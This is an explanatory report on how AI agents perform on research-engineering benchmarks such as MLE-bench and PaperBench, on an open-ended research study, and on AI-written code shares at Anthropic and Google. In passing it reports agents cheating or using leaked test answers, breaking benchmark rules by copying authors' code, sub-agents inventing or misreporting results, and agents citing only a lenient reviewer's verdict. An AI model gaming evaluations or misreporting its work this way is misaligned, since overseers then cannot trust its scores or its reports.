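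| August 2026 | Praxist with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.0% | One pass, best attempt that survived an integrity check |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | 70.7% | 24 hours |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | 76.0% | 48 hours |

In *Pro² Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) call their 76.0% the highest rate on the full benchmark, although Praxist reached 80.0% three months earlier under different rules. For Praxist, Li and colleagues report the highest-scoring attempt on each task after discarding more than 90,000 attempts, which is closer to the best of many tries than to a single one. They also ran up to eight experiments at once on each task, using GPUs much faster than the A10 in OpenAI's standard setup, and they don't compare their result with the public leaderboard. Another agent, Disarray, reached 77.8% in February 2026, but OpenAI marks it as having used leaked test answers.

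The Claude Code result is perhaps the most informative, since general-purpose scaffolds reached less than 5% in 2024. Its recorded cost was $38,370 for the 75 tasks, or about $500 each, compared with about $41 a task for Praxist, which used a cheaper model. Claude Code lost its scores on five tasks after a check for severe cheating, and Li and colleagues had to replace Praxist's best attempt on nine tasks because the earlier attempts it was built on had problems.

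### Whether MLE-bench still distinguishes models

MLE-bench scores clearly separate 2026 agents from 2024 agents, but they are a poor guide to which of today's leading models is better. One reason is that scores depend heavily on the scaffold. OpenAI's leaderboard lists two versions of Famou-Agent, both running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first earned medals in 43.6% of attempts in October 2025, and its successor earned them in 59.6% less than three months later. By August 2026, a ScienceFlow agent running on an inexpensive open model had outscored agents that used Claude Opus 4.6.

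Conditions also differ. Huawei's team estimated that with one GPU per task, ScienceFlow would have scored 63.6% instead of 70.2%. In *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026), the agent ML-Master 2.0 had two GPUs and was tested after building up experience on 407 other Kaggle competitions.

Scores have become similar on the easiest and hardest tasks. Six entries in Huawei's comparison earned medals in exactly 80.3% of attempts on the Low tier, and every entry scored between 40% and 47% on the High tier. Almost all the difference between the leaders comes from the 38 Medium tasks. OpenAI says that the top and median scores are very close on the leaderboards of three Low competitions. In one of them, the gold threshold is 0.99823 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

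Medal counts are also a crude measure of performance. On the 70 tasks where both Claude Code and Praxist had a score, Claude Code did better on 36 and Praxist on 33, with one tie, yet Praxist won five more medals overall. *MLE-World* (2026) compared several search methods on some of the MLE-bench tasks and found that 17 of the 31 gold medals came from one task and that no method won a medal on nine others. Its plain AIDE agent won twice as many golds as another method that produced valid entries more often and placed about ten percentage points higher on the human leaderboards on average. *AIRA_2* (2026) therefore ranks agents by their average position on the human leaderboard, which gives credit for moving from the 50th percentile to the 80th even when neither earns a medal.

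### From medals to laboratory work

An agent that earns a medal has prepared data, written training code, run it and fixed what went wrong, as research engineers do. However, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues were cautious about generalizing from this result. Like the RE-Bench tasks, Kaggle competitions have a clear problem and one number to improve. Their data is also clean and documented, whereas engineers at a lab often have to work out which data to use.

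The models are also small. An agent can train its iceberg classifier on 1,283 images many times in a day, so it can try almost anything. According to Chen and colleagues, MARS, an earlier agent, typically tries more than 70 versions of its code on a challenging MLE-bench task. A lab could test that many versions in small trial runs, but not if a change only shows its effect on thousands of chips. Pro² Agent's results are more relevant here, because it is meant to choose its experiments more carefully and reached medal level within five rounds on challenging tasks. Even so, MLE-bench does not test whether an agent can keep a large training run going across a cluster.

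The comparison with people is also loose, and Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues called it "not apples-to-apples" in slides for the ICLR machine-learning conference. Human entrants often had weeks or months, could usually submit up to five entries a day and saw a score for each on a public leaderboard. Agents have a day and see no score. But agents use methods and pretrained models that didn't exist when many of the competitions ran, some of them in 2013. OpenAI's team points out that only nine people have ever won medals in 75 Kaggle competitions, but that is partly because each competition takes a person so long.

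Nobody recorded how many hours the human teams worked, so a medal can't be converted into time saved. An 80% medal rate could mean that an agent replaces a month of a skilled team's work or that it beats many part-time hobbyists, and the leaderboard doesn't show which. RE-Bench, by contrast, gave people and agents the same number of hours on the same task.

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, which reports the model's safety tests, allows a more direct check because it gives results on 30 MLE-bench competitions alongside results on problems from the company's own research. GPT-5.5 had a higher medal rate in the competitions than its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, but its median score of 50.5% on 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix was not a significant improvement. Another test used 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a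 day, and the best reported score was 5.8%, by the older GPT-5.3-Codex. Newer models may well do better on all three tests.

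## PaperBench and attempts at new research

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is a benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code. An agent has to understand the paper's idea, write the software, run the experiments and reproduce the reported results. This is closer to a research engineer's work than a Kaggle competition is. The papers come from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), whose organisers selected all 20 for special presentation. The best agent in OpenAI's main test at launch earned 21% of the marks.

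### How a replication earns marks

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a paper and a list of clarifications from its authors. The agent submits a folder of code with a single script that reruns the study. The researchers ran each script on a fresh machine with one mid-range GPU to distinguish results the code produced from numbers the agent had typed into a file. Agents could browse the internet but were not allowed to use the original authors' code or anyone else's replication. Agents broke this rule in 10 of 646 runs, and those runs scored zero.

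Most attempts get part of a paper right, so each paper has a rubric that gives partial credit. OpenAI's engineers drafted each rubric and then revised it with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. The rubric is a tree that divides the full replication into smaller and smaller parts until an expert could check each remaining requirement, called a leaf, in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, with between 69 and 1,963 in each. Some leaves require the code to implement a step correctly, some require that step to have run when the script did, and the rest require the output to agree with the paper.

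Each leaf scores 1 or 0. The score at any higher point in the tree is the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

score = Σ (wᵢ × sᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score of part i and wᵢ is its weight, which reflects the part's importance to the paper, not its difficulty.

Suppose a paper proposes a way to shrink a language model and claims that the smaller model stays accurate. A very small rubric for it, with one agent's results, might look like this.

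| Branch | Leaf | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method (weight 2) | The code shrinks the model as described | 2 | 1 |
| Method | The code retrains the smaller model | 1 | 1 |
| Method | The code includes the rival method | 1 | 0 |
| Comparison (weight 3) | The code for the comparison is correct | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison | The comparison ran | 1 | 0 |
| Comparison | The accuracy matches the paper's | 2 | 0 |

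The method branch scores 3/4 and the comparison branch scores 1/4, so the whole submission scores (2 × 3/4 + 3 × 1/4) / 5, or 45%, even though the agent never got the comparison to run and reproduced none of the paper's findings. Starace and colleagues deliberately gave credit for unexecuted code so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. A score of 45% therefore doesn't mean that an agent can replicate 45% of papers, or 45% of the findings in one.

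The choice of papers also limits what can be inferred about frontier labs from a score. OpenAI's team left out papers that needed several machines to train a model, papers that relied on closed models such as GPT-4, and papers whose authors mostly worked at places unlikely to cooperate, including some commercial labs. These filters made the benchmark practical to run, but they removed much of the research most similar to a frontier lab's and left 20 papers of academic scale.

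### Checking the grader

An expert needs tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so OpenAI used a grader built on o3-mini. It checks one leaf requirement at a time against the paper and the most relevant files from the submission, and marks each requirement pass or fail. Grading an attempt this way costs about $66. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would cost about $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour.

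PaperBench includes a second benchmark, JudgeEval, to test how far its grader can be trusted. JudgeEval uses partial replications of five papers that people had graded leaf by leaf. The o3-mini grader agreed with the people on 83% of the leaves, compared with 48% for random guessing. The larger model o1 agreed on 84% but cost $830 per paper.

The grader was much better at judging leaves about results than leaves about code. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a grader passes bad work or fails good work, was 0.94 on results and 0.72 on code. Agents earn most of their marks on code, where the grader is least reliable. Some of these errors will cancel out over hundreds of leaves, but not if the grader consistently gives too much credit to code that only looks right. The JudgeEval submissions don't settle whether it does, because OpenAI's team wrote them from scratch or adapted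 them from the papers' original code, and none was an attempt to fool the grader. Agents can't see the rubric, which makes PaperBench harder to exploit than RE-Bench, where they could read the scoring program.

### The first scores, and the PhDs

Six models each had three tries at every paper, with up to 12 hours per try. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, o1 scored 13.2% and the other four scored 6% or less. Every model except Claude often stopped early, writing that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. OpenAI's team then tried a scaffold that didn't let the model stop early and told it to work on one small step at a time. This reversed the order of the top two models, with o1 rising to 24.4% and Claude falling to 16.1%.

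For a human comparison, OpenAI recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. They attempted four papers, with three people on each, working part-time over four weeks and recording their hours. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. One of these ended at 24 hours, leaving three papers for the full comparison. On those three, the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6%.

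In a 36-hour run, o1 led at first and the participants moved ahead after about 24 hours, a reversal similar to the one in RE-Bench. o1 wrote a lot of code within the first hour and then hardly improved. The participants started slowly, probably because they were reading the paper.

The 15-point gap compares the best of three human attempts with o1's average over three runs, which favours the people. The participants could also use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so their score reflects people working with the AI tools of the time rather than people alone. Nobody measured how long the same people would have taken without those tools, so the gap doesn't give an estimate of uplift.

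Splitting the scores by type of leaf shows where the agents fell short. The human figures cover the three papers, and the agents' figures cover the whole benchmark.

| | Code correct | Experiments ran | Results matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, main scaffold | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, step-by-step scaffold | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, step-by-step scaffold, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
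| Best human attempts | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The agents wrote plausible code but barely ran it. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI allowed each final script 12 hours, but the agents' scripts averaged five and a half minutes. Even the human participants matched fewer than a tenth of the results in 48 hours of work. The team estimates that an expert needs at least several days to replicate a good paper from its text alone.

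### PaperBench since launch

Starace and colleagues estimated that running o1 on all 20 PaperBench papers would cost $8,000, plus the cost of grading. They also released a cheaper version, Code-Dev, which grades only the code leaves and doesn't run anything. o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, but its scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Later work has often used shorter versions. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tests agents on a small subset of Code-Dev with a one-hour limit. A high score under those conditions is weak evidence that an agent could get a paper's experiments to work.

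OpenAI has also used PaperBench in its own safety testing. The GPT-5.2 system card lists it under AI self-improvement, the category for models' ability to do AI research, and the GPT-5.2-Codex card lists a ten-paper version. OpenAI judges the results of such tests against a threshold it calls High. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached that threshold for self-improvement, though OpenAI rated all three High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk.

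PaperBench also gets easier to pass as it ages, because the original code for almost all the papers is online and models can learn it in training. Starace and colleagues thought it unlikely that models in early 2025 had done so, since the papers were so recent, but they warned that later models might have.

### Rerunning a paper with its own code

Research engineers more often start from existing code than from scratch. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests the easier skill of getting existing code to run. Agents get the code and data behind 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science and must answer questions, such as what accuracy a model reached at a certain point in training, that require running the code. At the hardest level, agents have only a file of instructions to guide them and must work out which software to install and which command to run. A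 task counts as solved only if every answer is right.

In September 2024, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. Anthropic says that models saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. It notes that saturation can come below 100% because most benchmarks contain some faulty questions. This is quick progress on work that takes up much research time, since a team has to get published code working before it can compare its own idea with the published one.

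However, the papers in CORE-Bench were chosen to be easy to rerun. Siegel and colleagues took them from CodeOcean, a website that stores research code in a form that is easy to run. From 5,090 projects they kept 90, all of which ran in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls this a clear selection bias towards work that was already reproducible. Other papers are harder to reproduce. In a 2022 challenge that Siegel and colleagues analysed, independent researchers tried to reproduce 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data, and fully succeeded with only 18.

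*RECLAIM* (2026), a newer test of whether agents can reproduce a paper's claims, similarly objects that benchmarks limited to papers with working code can't show how agents perform on other papers. So a saturated CORE-Bench is compatible with low early scores on PaperBench, because getting a tidy project to run is far easier than rebuilding a study from its description.

### Two unpublished questions

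In both benchmarks, someone had already chosen the question, designed the experiments and found the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents only the question. They used papers that two teams had submitted to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, but had not yet made public. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent wrote its own paper on the central question of each submission, and one of the original authors graded it as a conference reviewer would. The agent couldn't look up the answer because it wasn't online, and the grader had spent months on the same problem.

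One question was whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by treating them as directions in the model's weights (its adjustable numbers). The other concerned TabPFN, a kind of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that, without access to the right answers, goes off when such a model becomes less accurate on new data.

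The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for GPUs, full use of a computer and the web, and five days to work. The agents could start copies of themselves to handle parts of the work and send drafts to AI reviewers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

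The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of GPU hours. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found the fault and repaired it. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. This is a big change from a year earlier, when PaperBench agents barely ran their own code, though the two tests are too different to compare on one scale.

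The personality paper still scored 2 out of 6, a reject, and the TabPFN paper scored 1, a strong reject.

### Why the authors rejected the papers

The TabPFN run shows that a capable engineer can still produce poor research. The agent began with several reasonable ideas for an alarm based on warning signs inside the model. It tested six approaches, mostly on data that it had artificially altered, and abandoned all of them within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided that no such alarm could exist and spent the rest of its time writing a paper on that conclusion. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called the step from a few failed signals to a general impossibility "a huge leap". The paper also proposed its own alarm, but Nguyen thought it was a copy or a fragment of published methods. The alarm scored 0.60 on real data, where 0.5 is chance, down from 0.76 on the artificially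 altered data.

The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when its first method showed some basic positive results. It then studied five traits it had picked by hand, including cheerfulness and formality. It measured each trait mainly by counting words typical of that trait in the output of a model it had just trained on text full of such words. David Africa, the reviewer, called this "potentially circular". He was also unconvinced that the approach was useful, since it did no better than an existing technique in the agent's own comparison.

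AI reviewers repeatedly rejected both agents' drafts and named many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats rather than rethinking the project. One outside reviewing tool was much more lenient than the others, and both agents cited its favourable verdict in their final reports. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

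Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might already be good enough to train better researchers, since the reviewers rejected two bad papers. They add that this doesn't show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one. Earlier evidence is discouraging. *RECLAIM* cites a case in which AI reviewers gave a set of AI-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave them 3.8. In another case, the share of AI-written papers judged comparable to human work rose from about 14% to 82% when a different model did the judging.

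The team found no sign of cheating in the agents' logs and code. The agents began with ambitious claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. In five cases, an agent started a copy of itself that invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught the error each time. These agents behaved better than the ones METR observed on RE-Bench, though an agent has less to exploit for a high score when a person reads and grades its paper.

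### How far two cases go

Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at this kind of research. Both questions required fresh ideas and had no fixed score to improve, and agents might do much better on a modest extension of known work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the failure. The new agent did better in finding a real dataset, but it again ran experiments too small to settle the question and contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing.

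The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions themselves, so they may have been harsher than a stranger would be. Some of the team are also known, by their own account, for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they chose the questions and interpreted the logs. They have released the reviews for others to check. Reviewers at ordinary conferences also disagree. In 2021, two NeurIPS committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers they both judged. But scores of 1 and 2 with detailed reasons are far from borderline, and it seems unlikely that bias alone produced them.

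A more serious gap is that no person did the same task with the same budget. The original researchers spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time. A skilled researcher given six days and a question from someone else's field might also write a paper that would be rejected. The result shows that these agents can't yet do a strong team's project in a week, which is a high bar, but not how they compare with a competent researcher over the same week. The study also didn't include Anthropic's most capable models. The company restricts what Claude Fable 5 will do in frontier AI research, and the study's team had no access to an unrestricted version.

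The failures matter more for the speed of AI development if more of that development is open-ended. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental work, in which a lab scales something up, sees what breaks and fixes it, and that this looks more like the part the agents did well. It also reports that Claude is getting better at choosing the next step in a research session. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be the ones that limit progress.

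Their design also leaves the agent to work alone after the question is set, apart from the AI reviewers. Someone who checked the TabPFN run after 14 hours would have found six failed ideas, a working set of experiments and most of the budget unspent, and could have suggested a better test in a few minutes. The study can't show how good the paper would have been with that help, or how much of the researcher's own time the agent would have saved.

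## The share of code written by AI at Anthropic and Google

The share of code written by AI is the figure labs announce most often about their own work. At Google it rose from about a quarter in October 2024 to three quarters in April 2026. At Anthropic it rose from the low single digits to over 80% in about fifteen months. The two companies count differently, and neither share measures how much faster the engineers work.

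### What each company counts

| Company and date | AI's share | What counts as AI's | Out of what total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2024 | 50% | Characters accepted from code completion | Accepted and typed characters, without pasted text |
| Google, October 2024 | Over 25% | Code that AI generated and engineers accepted | "All new code", with no method given |
| Google, autumn 2025 | 50% | As above | As above |
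| Google, April 2026 | 75% | As above | As above |
| Anthropic, before February 2025 | Low single digits | Code by Claude | Code merged into Anthropic's codebase |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude | All lines merged to production |
| Anthropic's leaders, 2026 | 90% or more | Code by Claude, including scripts and experimental code | An estimate, with no stated total |

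Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (Fortune, 2024). Computer Weekly quotes him as adding that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. In a blog post, *Cloud Next '26* (2026), he put the share at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn. He did not explain whether Google counts lines or characters, or how it treats code that an engineer rewrites after AI has drafted it.

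Google's engineers have published a more exact measure. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported that AI code completion, which suggests the next few words or lines as an engineer types, produced half of all code characters, excluding pasted text. That exclusion, rather than a decline in AI's role, explains why their figure was higher than the "more than a quarter" Pichai gave four months later.

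A later paper shows how much this choice matters. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, calculated the share both ways for the same four weeks of March 2025. With pasted text in the total it was 28.7%, and without it 70.6%. If A is the number of characters accepted from AI, T the number typed and P the number pasted, the two figures are

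A / (A + T + P) = 0.287 and A / (A + T) = 0.706

Solving these gives about 29 characters from AI, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting in every 100. It is not clear whether pastes should count toward the total. Counting them makes AI's part in the writing look small, because an engineer who moves a function from one file to another pastes a lot of text without writing any. Ignoring them leaves out most of the text that went into the editor.

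The 28.7% is close to the share Pichai was announcing around that time, so his early figures probably included pasted text, though Google hasn't confirmed this. The formula also doesn't suit agents, which can write a whole change without anyone typing. Google hasn't published how it counts code written by agents, and part of the rise from 50% to 75% could come from a change in counting method.

Google's share also covers the whole company. One analysis by Tabachnyk and colleagues used data from about 54,000 developers, most of whom presumably work on products such as Search rather than on training AI models. The company-wide figure is therefore weak evidence about research engineering at Google DeepMind.

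Anthropic's figure is more relevant to research engineering than Google's because Anthropic is much smaller and exists mainly to build models, though its codebase also includes its products. Anthropic counts the lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's work, and because the lines not attributed to Claude include code generated by other programs rather than written by people.

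The leaders' estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* uses this higher figure in its headline and explains the difference in the text. The broader definition is arguably better for research engineering, since engineers often write code for a trial run and never merge it. But the 90% figure is the leaders' impression, not a count like the 80% figure.

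Neither company names an outsider who checked its figures. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) called Pichai's claims about time savings "pretty impossible to fact-check". He had claimed, for example, that agents and engineers finished a complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier.

### Amodei's forecast of 90%

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. Anthropic had released Claude Code the month before, and until then Claude had written only a tiny share of the company's merged code.

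Six months later Amodei said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude wrote 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it did on many teams, but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported only the first answer.

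Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published a little over seven months after Amodei's forecast, concluded that it had not come true. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, interpreted the forecast generously. It applied the 90% only to Anthropic, although Amodei had set no such limit, and was willing to count code that nobody would have written without AI, provided it was the sort of work that staff sometimes did. Even so, it estimated that AI wrote only about half of Anthropic's merged lines, though a minority of teams had reached about 90%. If the count included every useful script, including those run once and thrown away, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

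Redwood based its own estimate on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so that estimate is also hard to check. Its criticism of Amodei is easier to assess because the interviews are public. He qualified his claim when asked but never clearly withdrew it, and he had an incentive to suggest that his forecast was right and that AI was progressing quickly. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the number in a formal document with an exact method. The June 2026 account partly meets this request by stating what the 80% covers and what it misses, but it gives no detail on how code is attributed to AI.

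Redwood guessed that a reasonable version of the forecast would come true nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. The measured share in May 2026 was over 80%, which may or may not be enough. If a tenth of all merged lines were auto-generated, Claude's 80% would be 89% of the lines written by a person or an AI model. Amodei's timing was wrong by at least several months if the standard is merged code across the company. But the share rose from almost nothing to about half in eight months, and a forecaster who had dismissed his prediction altogether would have done worse.

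### Eight times as many lines

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. That number was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting snippets for engineers to copy, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

The baseline is slightly unclear. The introduction to Anthropic's account compares today's output with 2021–2025, while the main text compares it with 2024. Output was already rising in 2025, so including that year should raise the average and lower the multiple. The comparison with 2024 is more specific, and The Decoder also uses it.

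Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The company notes that it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the count. But AI can still inflate the count, because an engineer who doesn't have to type each line has less reason to keep a change short or to ask whether a tool is worth building.

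If an Anthropic engineer's daily output in 2026 is eight times what it was in 2024, and Claude wrote at least 80% of it, the remainder is up to 1.6 times the 2024 output. Taken literally, engineers might be writing up to 60% more code without Claude than they wrote in total before. That is hard to believe, and one employee told colleagues that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months.

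Anthropic's footnote on its counting method helps explain the remainder. Some of the 1.6 units must be Claude's own work that the attribution system missed. Some is auto-generated code, which is likely to grow as engineers and agents make more changes. Because total output has grown eightfold, the remainder also depends heavily on Claude's exact share, which Anthropic gives only as "more than 80%". At 87.5% the remainder would be exactly one unit, the same as in 2024, and at 95% it would be 0.4.

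Much of the extra code is work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer in Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic had been putting off this kind of cleanup and probably would not have spent four years on it, so the more reliable service was worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

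Code output is also growing outside the labs. Anthropic cites figures from GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, which recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, roughly fourteen times the 2025 rate. This does not necessarily mean that programmers are getting fourteen times as much done.

### How the same share fits different speeds

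The share of code depends on two quantities that have no fixed relation to an engineer's speed. Let h be the number of lines that people still write and m the total number of lines, both as multiples of the total before AI. Then

share = 1 − h/m

A 90% share means only that AI writes nine times as much code as engineers do (m = 9h). Engineers may write a tenth as much as before while the total stays the same (h = 0.1, m = 0.9), or they may write as much as ever while AI adds nine times that amount (h = 1, m = 9).

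Imagine three engineers who each used to merge 1,000 lines a week.

| Engineer | Lines by hand | Lines by AI | AI's share | Total lines | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna has AI write her usual code and spends the time she saves on instructions and checking | 100 | 900 | 90% | 1× | 1× |
| Ben does his usual work and has AI add charts and small tools, each line worth a twentieth of one of his own | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 10× | 1.45× |
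| Chloe directs agents on five projects in the time that one used to take | 500 | 4,500 | 90% | 5× | 5× |

Anna, Ben and Chloe all have the same share of AI-written code. The total number of lines doesn't rank them correctly either, because Ben merges twice as many lines as Chloe and gets much less done. Anna's share can rise from 90% to 99% if she stops typing almost entirely, with no change in her output.

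Redwood's argument about Anthropic resembles Ben's case. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI really wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code. Staff might also use AI as much as possible to learn how to work with it, or to try out their own company's product. One reader of Redwood's post objected that, since engineers are responsible for what they submit, this could be true of merged code only if its quality had fallen badly. The reader would have been surprised by an uplift below 4x. However, Anna's code could be as good as ever without any uplift, because she now spends the time checking code instead of typing it. In a March 2026 poll by Anthropic, the median estimate of uplift among research staff was about 4x, half the increase in lines of code.

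On a page listing ways its staff use AI, Google wrote that AI helped generate 30% of new code, but that AI support across the development process had raised engineering velocity by only an estimated 10%. The page doesn't define velocity.

Tabachnyk and colleagues offer better evidence on one tool, Transform Code, which edits code from a short written instruction. They compared about 36,000 Google developers who began using it in 2024 with about 18,000 who didn't, adjusting for role, seniority and earlier output. Adopters submitted 17.5% more changes per month. Developers chose whether to adopt the tool, so the groups may still have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The effect was largest in the first two months, possibly because the tool was new.

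The time developers spent actively coding each change, adjusted for its size, did not fall detectably. If they made more changes of similar size at the same pace, they must have spent more time coding, perhaps because they spent less time looking things up. Their searches for information got 3.6% shorter. Tabachnyk and colleagues describe the share of code written by AI as a "proxy" for productivity, but that share can also rise for technical reasons. When they reused earlier suggestions so that new ones appeared faster, AI's share rose by 41% relative to its previous level.

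In an October 2026 podcast interview, Pichai called the 75% figure "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google works on, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He preferred to talk about how much work engineers submit and how often Google has to roll it back. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* quotes him as saying that in the four weeks after the launch of Argon, Google's newest Gemini model, submitted changes rose by 30% and rollbacks fell by a third.

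If he meant the total number of rollbacks, the rate per change roughly halved. These are better measures than the share, because more code is of little use to a company that must keep withdrawing it. But some faults take longer than four weeks to appear. Mint also points out that the figures don't show how much of the improvement is due to AI. Even if Argon caused all of the 30% rise in changes, that is the gain over earlier AI tools, not over working without AI.

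### Quality and review

More code helps a lab only if it works and other engineers can build on it. On the first point, Anthropic reports that staff have had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less often for a year. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges whether each session clearly succeeded without corrections from the user, so a fault the user didn't notice could pass as a success. Staff may also have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

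Anthropic has no comparable measurement of whether its engineers can understand Claude's code, only staff opinion, which is divided. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Redwood estimates that Claude was already writing about half of the merged lines while, if these employees are right, its code was still worse. Engineers would later have to work with that code, and a count of merged lines doesn't include the extra work.

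Engineers also have to check the code that AI writes. Chandra and Tabachnyk noted in 2024 that engineers at Google were increasingly reviewing code instead of writing it, and that a suggestion is useful only if it saves more time than it takes to check. Review time fell by 7% when Google made Transform Code's edits easier to read.

The increase at Anthropic is far larger than that. If an engineer spent four hours a week reading colleagues' code in 2024, then with eight times as many lines per engineer, reading all of it at the same speed would take 32 hours. Anthropic reports that human review has become a new bottleneck, an instance of Amdahl's law.

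The company has responded by having Claude review code as well. An automated reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. People had missed these bugs, so catching even a third is a real gain. But the test doesn't show how often the reviewer would miss bugs that people normally catch, and Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms, which take up engineers' time.

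Claude can also share blind spots with the model that wrote the code, and a second reading by another copy would then add less safety than a second human reading. Staff may also be losing track of their work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. Anthropic's account doesn't include the share of merged code that a person still reads closely, which would help to show whether reviewers are keeping up.

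## Anthropic's own measurements of Claude's research work

Anthropic has published several measurements of how well Claude does parts of a researcher's job. Most appear in its June 2026 account, *When AI builds itself*, alongside the figures on merged code. In one test, Claude speeds up training code far more than a skilled person can in a working day. Other measurements, taken from real work at the company, cover how often Claude succeeds in coding sessions, how well it picks the next step in an investigation, and how much staff think it adds to their output. In September 2026 Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The session, next-step and index figures all depend on Claude's own judgement, so the method behind them matters a good deal.

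### Speeding up training code

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, much as participants did in RE-Bench's speed tasks. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would make it four times as fast in four to eight hours.

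The size of these multiples depends on how wasteful the starting code is. If 51 of every 52 minutes go on avoidable waste, such as a chip standing idle while it waits for data, removing all of it makes the code 52 times as fast. Engineers have already tuned the code for a lab's main training runs. If only 5% of that code's running time were avoidable, an equally skilled model could make it only about 1.05 times as fast. On a three-month run, that would still save four or five days, which is a lot of chip time. Anthropic therefore says that nobody should read the result as a real-world training speed-up, and that the useful comparisons are between models, or between a model and a person, on the same task.

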